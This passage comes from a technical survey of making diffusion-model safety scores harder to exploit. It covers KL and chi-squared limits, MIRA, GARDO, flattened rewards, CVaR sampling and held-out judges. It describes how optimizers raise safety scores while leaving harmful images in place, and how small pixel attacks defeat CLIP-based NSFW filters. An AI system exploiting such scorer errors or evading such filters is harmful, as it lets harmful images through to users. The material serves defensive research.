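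The black duck prompt resembles a malicious prompt in that the reward conflicts with the request. Tang and colleagues count it as a success when the duck stays black. With a safety reward, however, the conflicting part of the request is the harmful content, so a penalty that preserves the request also tends to preserve what the defender wants to remove. This may partly explain why 20% of the images in Peng and colleagues' experiment were still unsafe when only the noise was changed.

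Prompt-Noise Optimization avoids this difficulty by not penalizing changes to the embedding. The noise can then look ordinary while the altered embedding produces a different subject. The resulting images are typical for the new embedding but may be very rare for the original prompt. The noise penalty therefore protects image quality without keeping the results close to the reference distribution.

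### Comparing images instead of noise

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, argue that a penalty on noise is in the wrong place, because two nearly identical noise vectors can give very different images. Their method, MIRA, penalizes the divergence between the images themselves. If $z_0$ is the original noise and $z$ the optimized noise, it minimizes

$$-r(x_0) + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_0\mid z,c)\,\|\,p(x_0\mid z_0,c)\big)$$

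Nobody can compute this divergence directly for whole images, so they derive a substitute in four steps.

1. The final image is the last point on a path of partly denoised images. The KL divergence between two distributions of paths is never smaller than that between their final images, so it can serve as an upper limit.
2. Each denoising step adds Gaussian noise around a predicted mean $\mu_t$, so the logarithm of its probability is $-\|x_t-\mu_t\|^2/2\sigma_t^2$ plus a constant.
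3. The gradient of that logarithm, called the score function and written $s$, is $-(x_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t^2$. The expression in step 2 therefore equals $-\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2/2$ plus the same constant.
4. Subtracting the two logarithms and adding up the steps gives

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \sigma_t^2\left(\|s(x_t\mid z_0,c)\|^2 - \|s(x_t\mid z,c)\|^2\right)\right]$$

The algorithm generates one image from $z_0$ and records $S_0$, the sum of $\sigma_t^2\|s\|^2$ along its path. For each new $z$, it computes the corresponding sum $S$ and adds $\beta(S_0 - S)$ to the loss.

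This expression is hard to interpret as a KL divergence in the experiments, because Zhai and colleagues optimize the entire noise trajectory, as DNO does. Once every random number is fixed, the generator has only one possible output image. The KL divergence between two such single-image distributions is zero if the images are identical and infinite if they differ. The original formula makes sense only if some noise remains random, for example when the optimizer chooses the starting noise and the sampler draws the rest.

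The algorithm also departs from the derivation by taking $S_0$ from the old path and $S$ from the new one, whereas step 4 evaluates both terms on the same path. Since $S_0$ is constant, the penalty increases as $S$ falls and decreases as $S$ rises, and it can be negative, unlike a KL divergence. Under the formula in step 3, $S$ would be the total squared length of the added noise, so MIRA would be penalizing noise after all. The method seems to take the score function from the network instead, in which case $S$ reflects the size of the noise that the network predicts. The penalty may still be a useful measure of drift, but this has to be shown by experiment.

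The proof that close noise can give distant images uses a toy generator in which each step multiplies the current value by $\theta$ and adds fresh noise. For two starting values $z_1$ and $z_2$, the divergence after $T$ steps is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2$$

With $\theta = 1.1$, 50 steps, $\sigma = 1$ and starting values 0.1 apart, the average outputs are 11.7 apart. But the added noise spreads each set of outputs by about 256, so the two distributions are almost the same and the divergence is only 0.001 nats. The divergence is large only if $\theta$ is large; with $\theta = 100$, it would be about 50 nats. Zhai and colleagues assume that the corresponding quantity in a real network can be arbitrarily large, whereas Tang and colleagues assume that real generators respond smoothly to changes in noise.

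The toy example is stronger evidence when all the later noise is fixed, because the two outputs then really do differ by 11.7, although the starting values differed by 0.1. Zhai and colleagues also show pairs of real images that differ markedly after a tiny change in noise. But this is an objection to limiting the distance between old and new noise, which DNO's penalty does not do. The penalty allows the optimizer to move to completely different noise as long as the new noise looks random.

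### The price of staying close

In their main comparison, Zhai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 45 prompts, each for a picture of one animal. They optimized the Aesthetic Score and had GPT-4o compare each result with an image from the unmodified generator. They measured distribution shift with CMMD, a distance between collections of images, using 900 ordinary images as the reference.

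| Method | Aesthetic Score | Win rate against the unmodified generator | CLIP score | Distribution shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified generator | 5.37 | – | – | – |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 56% | 24.07 | – |
| DNO with its noise penalty | 9.04 | 42% | 22.96 | 0.281 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 60% | 25.96 | 0.063 |

DNO raised the reward by far the most, but its images lost more comparisons than they won. For the prompt "fly", it produced an attractive picture without a fly. MIRA stayed much closer to the generator's usual images and followed the prompts better, but its gain in reward was only about 8% of DNO's. Choosing the best of 50 images raised the reward more than twice as much as MIRA did, in about a third of the time.

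With 45 prompts, neither 42% nor 60% is clearly different from an even split. The direct comparison provides stronger evidence, as GPT-4o chose MIRA's images over DNO's 80% of the time across five random seeds, and 100 volunteers did so at almost the same rate. On SDXL, a larger generator, the volunteers preferred MIRA's images only 55.75% of the time. The human ratings are better evidence than GPT-4o's because GPT-4o had instructions to avoid vivid colours, extreme sharpening and unnatural lighting, which are typical signs of over-optimization.

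MIRA's gain in reward is small only for some scores. When Zhai and colleagues rewarded dark images, MIRA achieved 84% of DNO's gain. It also won 89% of comparisons with the unmodified generator, while DNO won 67%. A generator can darken a scene and leave its subject recognizable, so this reward may conflict less with staying close to ordinary images. The penalty weight also differed between rewards, from 0.2 for the Aesthetic Score to 1 for brightness. A higher weight gave lower rewards but images that matched their prompts better.

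None of these tests used a safety score or a malicious prompt. Removing harm might resemble darkening a picture, if the generator can easily draw a harmless version of the same scene, or it might require a change as large as the ones MIRA suppresses. In the second case, a small distribution shift would leave most of the harm in place. The comparison supports using an image-based penalty against oversaturated or irrelevant pictures, but it does not show whether such a penalty would reduce false-safe images.

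Zhai and colleagues also describe a version for scores without usable gradients, which a defender would need if a commercial service did the scoring. It generates two images from different noise, uses the score only to decide which is better, and adjusts both noise vectors accordingly. When they tested it by rewarding images that compress to small files, DNO's images became almost blank, while this version's images still showed the requested animal.

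### Penalizing only the doubtful images in training

When a developer trains the generator, the penalty usually compares it with a frozen copy of the original model. SafeDiffusion-R1 includes a KL penalty of this kind. The penalty also slows learning, because it limits useful changes as well as harmful ones.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks untrustworthy, roughly the 10% with the highest uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by comparing the training reward with two other scorers, the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it outscores on the training reward, minus the average share it outscores on the other two. For example, an image that outscores 90% of the batch on the training reward, but 40% and 20% on the other two, has an uncertainty of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

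The method also replaces the frozen copy with the current generator whenever the two have drifted too far apart, or after a set number of steps. It gives well-rewarded images more weight in training when they differ from the others in their group, so that the generator does not end up producing only one kind of image.

He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to do well on GenEval. They did not use the preference models PickScore and HPSv3 in training. Diversity measures how much images for the same prompt differ.

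| Training | GenEval | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No KL penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| KL penalty on all images | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, GenEval rose while preference scores and diversity fell, which is the usual pattern of over-optimization. Penalizing every image prevented these declines but lost nearly half the GenEval gain. GARDO kept the full gain and avoided most of the declines, although both preference scores ended slightly below those of the untrained generator. The paper also reports improvements in the Aesthetic Score and ImageReward, but these are weaker evidence because GARDO uses the same two models to select which images to penalize.

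SafeDiffusion-R1's training divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. In their own runs without a KL penalty, He and colleagues found that leaving out this division raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91, a small improvement.

Replacing the reference copy affects any safety guarantee, because the generator can end up far from the original model even if each round of training keeps it close to the previous one. If each round reaches its optimum under the same penalty weight, ten rounds with a new reference each time have the same effect as one round with a tenth of the weight, as the formula in the next part implies.

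A developer could try the same selective penalty with a safety score. Q16 might supply the reward and NudeNet a second score. If Q16 rated an explicit image safe but NudeNet flagged it, the image would count as doubtful and receive the penalty. An image that both scorers misjudge would escape it. On malicious prompts, the penalty also pulls the generator back towards its original images, most of which are openly unsafe.

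### What a KL limit guarantees

Write $q(x\mid c)$ for the reference distribution of images $x$ given the prompt $c$, $r(x)$ for the safety score, and $b$ for the weight of the penalty. The optimizer looks for the distribution $p$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_p[r(x)] - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

The solution is

$$p^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,q(x\mid c)\,e^{r(x)/b}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, substitute $p^*$ into the objective, which becomes $b\ln Z - b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the second is largest when $p = p^*$. If training then restarts with $p^*$ as the reference, the exponent becomes $2r(x)/b$, and it grows by the same amount with each further round.

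The optimum multiplies each image's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the image's score. Suppose a malicious prompt yields 25% safe images with a score of 0.90, 2% false-safe images with a score of 0.95, and 73% openly unsafe images with a score of 0.10. The optimum depends on $b$ as follows.

| Penalty weight $b$ | Safe | False-safe | Openly unsafe | KL divergence (nats) |
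|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 25% | 2% | 73% | 0 |
| 1 | 41.7% | 3.5% | 54.8% | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 86.5% | 8.9% | 4.6% | 1.08 |
| 0.1 | 88.3% | 11.6% | 0.1% | 1.31 |
| 0.01 | 7.8% | 92.2% | 0% | 3.44 |

A strong penalty leaves most of the harm in place, while under a weak one the slightly higher scores of false-safe images outweigh their rarity. The best setting lies in between. To find it, a developer would have to measure real harm with human ratings or a good independent judge, because the average safety score in the table keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

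A developer may instead set a fixed limit on the divergence. If the generator's images score as safe with probability $P$, making every image score as safe requires a divergence of at least $-\ln P$. On the 331 hard I2P prompts, Q16 rated 27% of single images safe, so the minimum is 1.31 nats. The optimizer reaches this minimum only by discarding the images that score as unsafe and leaving the proportions of the rest unchanged. If 2% of the original images are unsafe but score as safe, they make up 7.4% of the optimized output, the same ceiling as with rejection.

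The figure of 1.31 nats holds only if every prompt is equally likely to give a safe-scoring image. If half the prompts gave one 53% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, the average would still be 27%, but the average divergence would be 2.62 nats. A single limit for all prompts would then be looser than necessary for some and impossible to meet for others.

A limit also restricts how common false-safe images can become. Let $d$ be their probability in the reference distribution, $s$ their probability after optimization, and $e$ the limit in nats. Sorting the images into just two groups, false-safe and all others, cannot increase the divergence, so

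$$s\ln\frac{s}{d} + (1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-d} \le e$$

The terms $s\ln s + (1-s)\ln(1-s)$ are never below $-\ln 2$, and $-(1-s)\ln(1-d)$ is never negative. Dropping the second and using the first gives

$$s \le \frac{e+\ln 2}{\ln(1/d)}$$

Under a KL limit of 1.31 nats, false-safe images that were one in a million of the original model's outputs can make up at most 14% of the optimized output. If they were 2% of the original outputs, the bound is 51%. These bounds assume the worst case, in which the optimizer uses the entire limit to produce more false-safe images. A KL limit therefore gives useful protection against errors that the generator almost never makes, but little against errors that it already makes fairly often.

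A slightly looser limit makes the second case much worse. Once every image scores as safe, the optimizer can use any remaining divergence to change the proportions among them. One extra nat would allow the false-safe share to rise from 7.4% to as much as 63%. An operator who sets the limit loose enough for the method to work on difficult prompts therefore gives up most of the protection on easier ones.

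### Heavy-tailed errors and stricter penalties

A KL limit can fail completely if the score has no upper bound and its errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose one image in a million has a falsely high score of 100 or more, and one in a trillion has a falsely high score of 10,000 or more. Moving 1% of the output to the first group increases the KL divergence by about 0.08 nats and the average score by at least 1. Moving 0.4% to the second group increases the divergence by about the same amount, but raises the average score by at least 40.

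Within the same limit, the optimizer can raise the average score by any amount by going further into the tail. This changes only a tiny share of the images and leaves the rest as unsafe as before. With light-tailed errors, going further into the tail does not help. If the two scores were 14 and 28 instead of 100 and 10,000, the same changes would add 0.14 and 0.11 to the average.

A safety score that is a probability between 0 and 1 avoids this failure, because moving 1% of the images can raise the average by at most 0.01. The logit of that probability has no upper bound, so training on logits removes this protection. A bounded score can still be over-optimized, as the table of penalty weights shows.

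A different measure of distance gives tighter limits. The *chi-squared divergence* is

$$\chi^2(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i \frac{p_i^2}{q_i} - 1$$

It squares the ratio between new and old probabilities, so making a rare image common becomes very expensive. With a chi-squared penalty, the optimal ratio $p/q$ grows in proportion to the score above some cut-off and is zero below it, instead of growing exponentially. If $C$ is the limit on this divergence, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

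$$s \le d + \sqrt{C\,d(1-d)}$$

Making every image score safe requires a chi-squared divergence of at least $1/P - 1$, or 2.70 when $P$ is 27%. The two kinds of limit can therefore be compared with each set just loose enough for every image to score safe.

| False-safe images in the reference distribution | Upper bound with the KL limit | Upper bound with the chi-squared limit |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 14% | 0.16% |
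| 2% | 51% | 25% |

The stricter measure nearly eliminates very rare errors but only halves the bound for common ones. It also prevents the unlimited growth in the heavy-tailed case, as long as the scores have finite variance under the reference distribution.

These guarantees depend on measuring the divergence, which is difficult for a gradient search because the defender would have to know how likely each optimized image was under the original generator. Neither random-looking noise nor MIRA's $S$ provides that likelihood. Best-of-k needs no such measurement, because choosing among $k$ independent images can make any type of image at most $k$ times as likely as before. With $k = 10$, an error that occurred once in a million images remains rarer than one in 100,000, while an error that occurred in 2% of images can rise to about 18%. The drawback is that many malicious prompts yield no acceptable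 image in ten tries, as Peng and colleagues' results showed.

### When the reference distribution is unsafe

These limits all compare the optimized images with what the generator would produce for the same prompt. An attacker who changes the prompt also changes the reference distribution, and the limits don't penalize that change.

Two of the invented prompts from the discussion of attacks each yield 90% unsafe images. Assume that the scorer rates every safe image as safe, along with 5% of the unsafe images from the first prompt and 40% of those from the second. For the first prompt, 14.5% of all images score as safe. Making every image score as safe requires a divergence of at least 1.93 nats from the original model's distribution, and at that minimum 31% of the images are still unsafe. For the second prompt, 46% score as safe, so the minimum divergence is only 0.78 nats, but 78% of the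 images are still unsafe. The more successful attack needs the smaller correction, so a low divergence does not show that the output is harmless.

One possible remedy is a safer reference distribution, such as the images that Safe Latent Diffusion produces. Q16 rated 42% of its single images unsafe on the hard I2P prompts, so making every image score safe would require a KL divergence of at least 0.54 nats from this reference, instead of 1.31 from the original. Even if false-safe images still made up 2% of the reference, the smaller KL allowance would lower the bound on their share of the outputs from 51% to 32%. Peng and colleagues tested Safe Latent Diffusion only as a rival method, so this combination remains untested.

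Safe Latent Diffusion would also make the images less faithful to the prompt, and it helps less against adversarial prompts. Another option is the distribution of images for a harmless rewording of the prompt, but this works only if the prompt has a readable meaning, and many of Ring-A-Bell's prompts don't have one.

Image editing raises the same issue in a simpler form. *RewardFlow* (Susladkar, Jang and colleagues, 2026) steers edits with several rewards at once and adds a "KL tether", which pulls the result back towards the original picture to preserve its identity and layout. If a defender used such a tether to repair an unsafe image, it would pull the result back towards the unsafe image. The defender would have to exempt the harmful region or tether the result to a version already made safe.

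During training, a developer can apply the KL penalty differently to harmless and malicious prompts. The penalty helps preserve the original generator's images on harmless prompts, where those images are what users want. For malicious prompts, the developer could drop the penalty or measure it from a safer generator. Dropping it is risky because nothing would then prevent the blurred and distorted images that some of Kumar and colleagues' rewards produced. A safer reference generator provides a definite target, much as SC-DPO's safe images do, but its quality depends on whoever decided which images were safe.

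## Making the safety score harder to exploit

Limiting how much the outputs can change does not correct the score's errors. A developer can also change the score, or how a system uses it, to make these errors rarer or harder to exploit. Few researchers have tested such changes with a safety score, so much of the evidence comes from scores for aesthetic quality and human preference.

### Combining scorers

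Adding a second scorer helps less if it tends to make the same errors as the first. Suppose two scorers each accept 5% of unsafe images, and a system accepts an image only if both do. If their errors are independent, 0.25% of unsafe images pass (0.05 × 0.05). If both classify the same CLIP features, the second will often accept an unsafe image that the first accepted. If it does so four times in five, 4% of unsafe images pass.

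| Check | Unsafe images accepted | Unsafe images an attacker needs for an even chance that one passes |
|---|---|---|
| One scorer | 5% | 14 |
| Two scorers that share most errors | 4% | 17 |
| Two scorers with independent errors | 0.25% | 277 |

A second scorer can therefore hinder an attacker a great deal or hardly at all. It also blocks more harmless images. If each scorer wrongly flags 3% of safe images, two independent scorers flag 5.9%. The table covers only images that arrive at random. A gradient search that follows both scores moves towards images that both scorers misjudge, so it may succeed much more often.

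In Prompt-Noise Optimization, Peng and colleagues averaged Q16's loss with that of MHSC's classifier for sexual content. The share of unsafe images fell from 52% to zero in the sexual category and from 58% to zero in the shocking category. They measured safety only with the same combined score, so these figures show little more than that the optimizer reached its target. The images also matched their prompts less well, with an average CLIP score of 21.9 over the seven I2P categories, compared with 23.2 when Q16 was the only target.

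Averaging can also prevent MHSC from making up for Q16's poor detection of nudity. An image passes when the average probability of safety exceeds 0.5, so a nude picture that Q16 rates 0.95 and MHSC rates 0.10 passes with 0.525. Using the lower of the two scores would avoid this, because the optimizer would then have to get a passing score from both.

Training on a weighted sum of rewards can also work no better than training on just one. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on four rewards for prompt fidelity and human preference, none of them a safety score. They counted how many images beat the original model's on all four rewards. With four different weighted sums, 12.4% to 13.4% of images did so, compared with 13.7% after training on the best single reward.

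They argue that a weighted sum pushes every prompt towards the same target, and that the generator learns shortcuts on prompts that cannot reach it. Their method generates 50 images for each prompt, keeps those that no other image matches or beats on every reward, and uses their scores as the target for that prompt. This raised the share to 17.1%. Malicious prompts might benefit from separate targets, since the image most faithful to such a prompt is unsafe and there may be no image that scores highly on both fidelity and safety. The method restrains only the defender's optimizer, and nobody has reported testing it with a safety score.

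### Shared features and adversarial training

*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, offers some evidence on how far detectors share errors. It tested attacks computed against each of seven detectors on the other six. The attacks transferred mostly between detectors of the same design family, and each had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one detector. These detectors do not judge safety, but several use CLIP features, as many safety scorers do.

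*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) found the same dependence in a real safety scorer. LAION, the group behind the LAION-5B image collection, filters explicit images with a small classifier on top of CLIP. Croce and colleagues attacked it using only the CLIP encoder, without knowledge of the classifier, and changed each pixel by at most 8/255, about 3% of its range. The classifier's accuracy on unsafe images fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. Other scorers built on the same encoder may fail in the same way.

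The usual remedy is *adversarial training*, which trains a network on the most damaging small changes to each image. Croce and colleagues applied it to the CLIP encoder instead of the classifier. If $\phi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one, training minimizes

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)-\phi(x+\delta)\|^2$$

For each image $x$, the algorithm finds the change $\delta$ that moves the features furthest from their original values, then adjusts the encoder to bring them back. This training needs no safety labels. Because the features of ordinary images stay close to the original ones, a developer could use the new encoder with an existing scorer.

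To detect explicit images, Croce and colleagues gave each test image the label of the most similar image in a small labelled collection. The table shows the share of images that each detector classified correctly.

| Detector | Safe images | Unsafe images | Unsafe images under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2% | 99.6% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP | 95.4% | 99.4% | 4.2% |
| Adversarially trained CLIP | 92.2% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
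| LAION's detector and adversarially trained CLIP, unsafe if either flags it | 89.6% | 99.8% | 91.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by about three percentage points on safe images and one on unsafe ones, a small loss for such a gain in robustness. In the combined test, Croce and colleagues attacked the two detectors separately and counted an unsafe image as missed if both attacks succeeded. If the errors were independent, both attacks would have succeeded on 0.718 × 0.172, or 12.3%, of the images. They succeeded on 9.0%, so two CLIP-based detectors can complement each other if their encoders differ enough. But an attacker who also knows LAION's classifier can fool it every time, which makes the combination no better than the adversarially trained detector alone.

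These attacks change pixels directly, which a user can do by uploading an image but not by typing a prompt. A prompt can change an image far more than 3% per pixel, for example by asking for a painting, and adversarial training offers little protection against changes that large. Adversarial training may help more with the defender's own gradient search. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and maximized its similarity to the features of a real picture. The search produced noise with ordinary CLIP but a recognizable copy of the picture with the adversarially trained version. A safety score built on such an encoder should therefore be harder to raise without changing what the image shows, although they did not test this with an image generator.

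Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered images much more when the task is harder. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares classifiers on ImageNet, where they must recognize a thousand kinds of object. The adversarially trained classifiers are 50% to 84% accurate on unaltered images and 26% to 64% accurate under attack, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 93.58% on unaltered images. The gap is still substantial when adversarially trained and ordinary models share the same architecture. A scorer that must separate many kinds of harm may lose more accuracy than Croce and colleagues' detector, which only had to recognize explicit images.

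### Taking the gradient from a flattened reward

Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR conference, argue that adversarial training is impractical for models of human preference because it requires larger models and more labelled data. Their method leaves the reward model $r$ unchanged and trains the generator on a *flattened reward*, the lowest score within a small distance $\rho$ of the image:

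$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\;\approx\; r\!\left(x-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\|\nabla r(x)\|}\right)$$

The approximation takes one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. For example, a safe image might score 0.80, with everything near it scoring at least 0.78, while a false-safe image scores 0.95 but a slightly altered copy scores 0.30. The ordinary reward is higher for the false-safe image, but the flattened reward is higher for the safe one, at 0.78 compared with 0.30. Kim and Sim similarly move the generator's weights a little in the direction that lowers the reward, compute the gradient there and apply it to the original weights.

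This works against narrow peaks in the score. It would not help with a broad blind spot, such as Q16's for nudity, where an unsafe image and all its neighbours score well. It also would not help if the score rises steadily in one direction, as in the earlier example where the logit was a weighted sum of many small effects. Flattening lowers such a sum by the same amount everywhere, so its gradient doesn't change.

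Kim and Sim trained generators on HPS and checked them with PickScore and ImageReward, which they did not train on. Their results are for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS's own test prompts. AlignProp and ReFL are existing methods that train on a reward's gradient.

| Training | HPS | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 20.21 | 0.032 |
| AlignProp, flattened reward | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
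| ReFL | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| ReFL, flattened reward | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.903 |

AlignProp alone raised HPS but lowered PickScore, a mild case of over-optimization. Flattening reversed that drop and also raised HPS, so it does more than restrain the optimizer. The gains over ReFL are small, perhaps because ReFL had not lowered either of the outside scores.

During a separate training run, PickScore and ImageReward were lower when HPS dropped more steeply around the generated images, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67 respectively. The steepness and both scores may simply have changed as training went on, so this is weak evidence that steepness causes over-optimization. Seventeen people compared images from the larger generators SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 and preferred the flattened versions in 57% to 68% of comparisons. Kim and Sim consider this study too small for firm conclusions.

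A defender could use a flattened safety score in the same way, but Kim and Sim did not test one. Using it would not directly help or hinder an attacker, because the original scorer still evaluates the finished image.

### Optimizing the worst outcomes

Suppose one generator produces 90 images with a danger score of 0 and 10 with a score of 1, while another produces 100 images that all score 0.1. Both average 0.1, so optimizing for a lower average does not favor the second generator, even though a malicious user who can keep generating will get a very dangerous image only from the first.

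Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, a paper from October, therefore optimize the *conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes. Over the worst 20%, it is 0.5 for the first generator above and 0.1 for the second. With cost $c$, reference distribution $q$ and penalty weight $b$, their method minimizes

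$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta[c]+b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta[c]=\min_\eta\left\{\eta+\frac{\mathbb{E}_p[\max(c-\eta,0)]}{1-\beta}\right\}$$

Setting $\beta=0.8$ selects the worst 20% of images, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight they get. The second formula is easier to optimize because, once the threshold $\eta$ is fixed, it is an ordinary average of a modified cost. At $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.8$, this cost is the same for all images below the threshold, and any excess above it is multiplied by five. A one-dimensional search finds $\eta$. The sampler then draws several candidates at each denoising step and favours those with a low predicted cost, without changing the generator's weights.

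The previous section's example shows how this could improve safety. A malicious prompt produced 25% safe images scoring 0.90, 2% false-safe images scoring 0.95 and 73% openly unsafe images scoring 0.10. If the loss is one minus the score, the best distributions under the two objectives are as follows.

| Penalty weight $b$ | Average cost: false-safe | Average cost: openly unsafe | Worst 20%: false-safe | Worst 20%: openly unsafe |
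|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 54.8% | 2% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 8.9% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 11.6% | 0.1% | 7.4% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 92.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the middle rows, the threshold is 0.10, the cost of the safe images. False-safe images then gain nothing from their slightly higher scores, and their share stays at the ceiling for rejection. With a strong penalty, the tail objective changes nothing, because removing enough unsafe images to improve the worst 20% would require too much divergence. With a weak penalty, the threshold drops to 0.05 and only false-safe images remain. The method targets the outcomes with the worst scores, which never include false-safe images.

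Liang and Yu's guarantee concerns how closely the sampler matches the best distribution. Let $\varepsilon_v$ be the error in the predicted costs, $\varepsilon_\eta$ the error in the threshold, $T$ the number of steps, and $l$ and $u$ the lowest and highest possible costs. With high probability, the two distributions differ in the probability of any set of images by at most

$$\frac{e^{R/b}}{2b}\sqrt{T}\,\varepsilon_v+\frac{\lambda\,\varepsilon_\eta}{4b(1-\beta)},\qquad R=(u-l)\left(1-\lambda+\frac{\lambda}{1-\beta}\right)$$

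For costs between 0 and 1, 50 steps, $b=1$, $\lambda=1$ and $\beta=0.8$, the bound multiplies $\varepsilon_v$ by about 525. To keep the first term below ten percentage points, the predictions would have to be accurate to about 0.0002. At $b=0.2$ the factor exceeds a trillion. The proof also assumes that the chosen type of predictor can represent the true expected costs and that the sampler draws from the exact distribution at each step, whereas a practical sampler chooses among a few candidates. Under these assumptions, the guarantee establishes that the errors vanish with enough data, but it is not useful for judging the safety of a real service.

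The image experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two rewards, one for images that compress to small files and one for aesthetic quality. For the prompt "cat", the average compression reward of the worst 20% of images was −89.7 with the ordinary method and −78.4 with the new one, and the overall average also improved. Compression is measured exactly, so that reward has no errors to exploit. The aesthetic score does have such errors, and the worst 20% improved only from 5.515 to 5.534 on it.

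### Probes that predict the score

Liang and Yu's sampler and Han and Lee's trained policy both rely on predicting the final cost from unfinished images, which Han and Lee's policy does with a latent probe. Such a predictor learns from a scorer's ratings, so if the scorer rates an unsafe image as safe, the predictor learns that error. More training examples of the same kind only make it reproduce the error more accurately.

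The predictor adds its own mistakes to the scorer's. If a scorer catches 90% of unsafe images and a probe recognizes 94% of those, the probe catches 0.90 × 0.94, or about 85%, of unsafe images, plus any it flags by luck among those the scorer missed. Comparing the probe with the scorer would reveal only the 6% of the scorer's catches that the probe misses, because the images the scorer missed count as safe. Liang and Yu's bound has the same limitation, because its first term measures the predictor's error against the final score, which it treats as correct.

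Optimization can increase the share of errors that come from the probe itself, because a policy that learns to lower the probe's rating may do so on images that the full scorer would still flag. Checking the finished image with the full scorer catches these cases, but not errors the probe inherited from that scorer.

### Stopping at the threshold

Prompt-Noise Optimization stops as soon as Q16's probability of safety passes 50%. Raising that probability from 30% to 50% increases the logit by 0.85, while raising it from 30% to 99% would increase the logit by 5.44, more than six times as much. Stopping early therefore greatly restrains the defender's optimizer, but it doesn't hinder an attacker. Peng and colleagues did not compare thresholds, so their experiments don't show how much of the agreement between Q16 and their panel of vision-language models depends on stopping at 50%.

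Training has no natural threshold of this kind, because the score is an average over many prompts, and some prompts go wrong sooner than others. Ba and colleagues also object that early stopping halts training before the images collapse but does not remove the cause. In their method, GPT-4o inspects samples at regular intervals for early signs that the generator is exploiting a reward. When it finds them, the system drops that reward and returns to an earlier version of the generator. GPT-4o agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples, and the inspections made up 0.4% of the training cost. It was looking for visible damage to the image. A false-safe image can look flawless, so a similar inspector for safety would have to recognize the harm itself.

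### Keeping one judge out of the optimization

A scorer becomes part of the optimization if it is used to decide when to stop or which reward to drop. GARDO's uncertainty test compares the training reward with two other scorers, so those scorers also become part of the optimization. If Q16 and MHSC are combined in one objective, neither can serve as an independent check. A developer with several scorers therefore has to decide which ones to optimize and which one to hold back. The held-back scorer should not be used to compute gradients, select images, choose settings or decide when to stop, and it should preferably use a different image encoder from the others.

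The reported percentage depends heavily on the choice of judge. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how unsafe training images affect a generator, four safety classifiers rated the same images. For one version of the generator, their estimates of the unsafe share ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%, but all four showed nearly the same pattern across seven versions. Comparisons may therefore be more reliable than single percentages. That agreement may not extend to optimized images, since Q16 ranked some defences very differently from Peng and colleagues' panel.

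A final judge can also block images in a running service, which hinders both kinds of optimizer. The defender's search has no access to the judge's gradient, and an attacker must find a prompt that gets past both the scorer and the judge. Retrying weakens this protection, as it does with simple rejection. If the optimizer produces only false-safe images for some prompt and the judge misses 5% of them, the user gets a harmful image 5% of the time with one attempt and 40% of the time with up to ten independent attempts. It is safer to refuse the request after the first rejection and limit how often the same account can try again.
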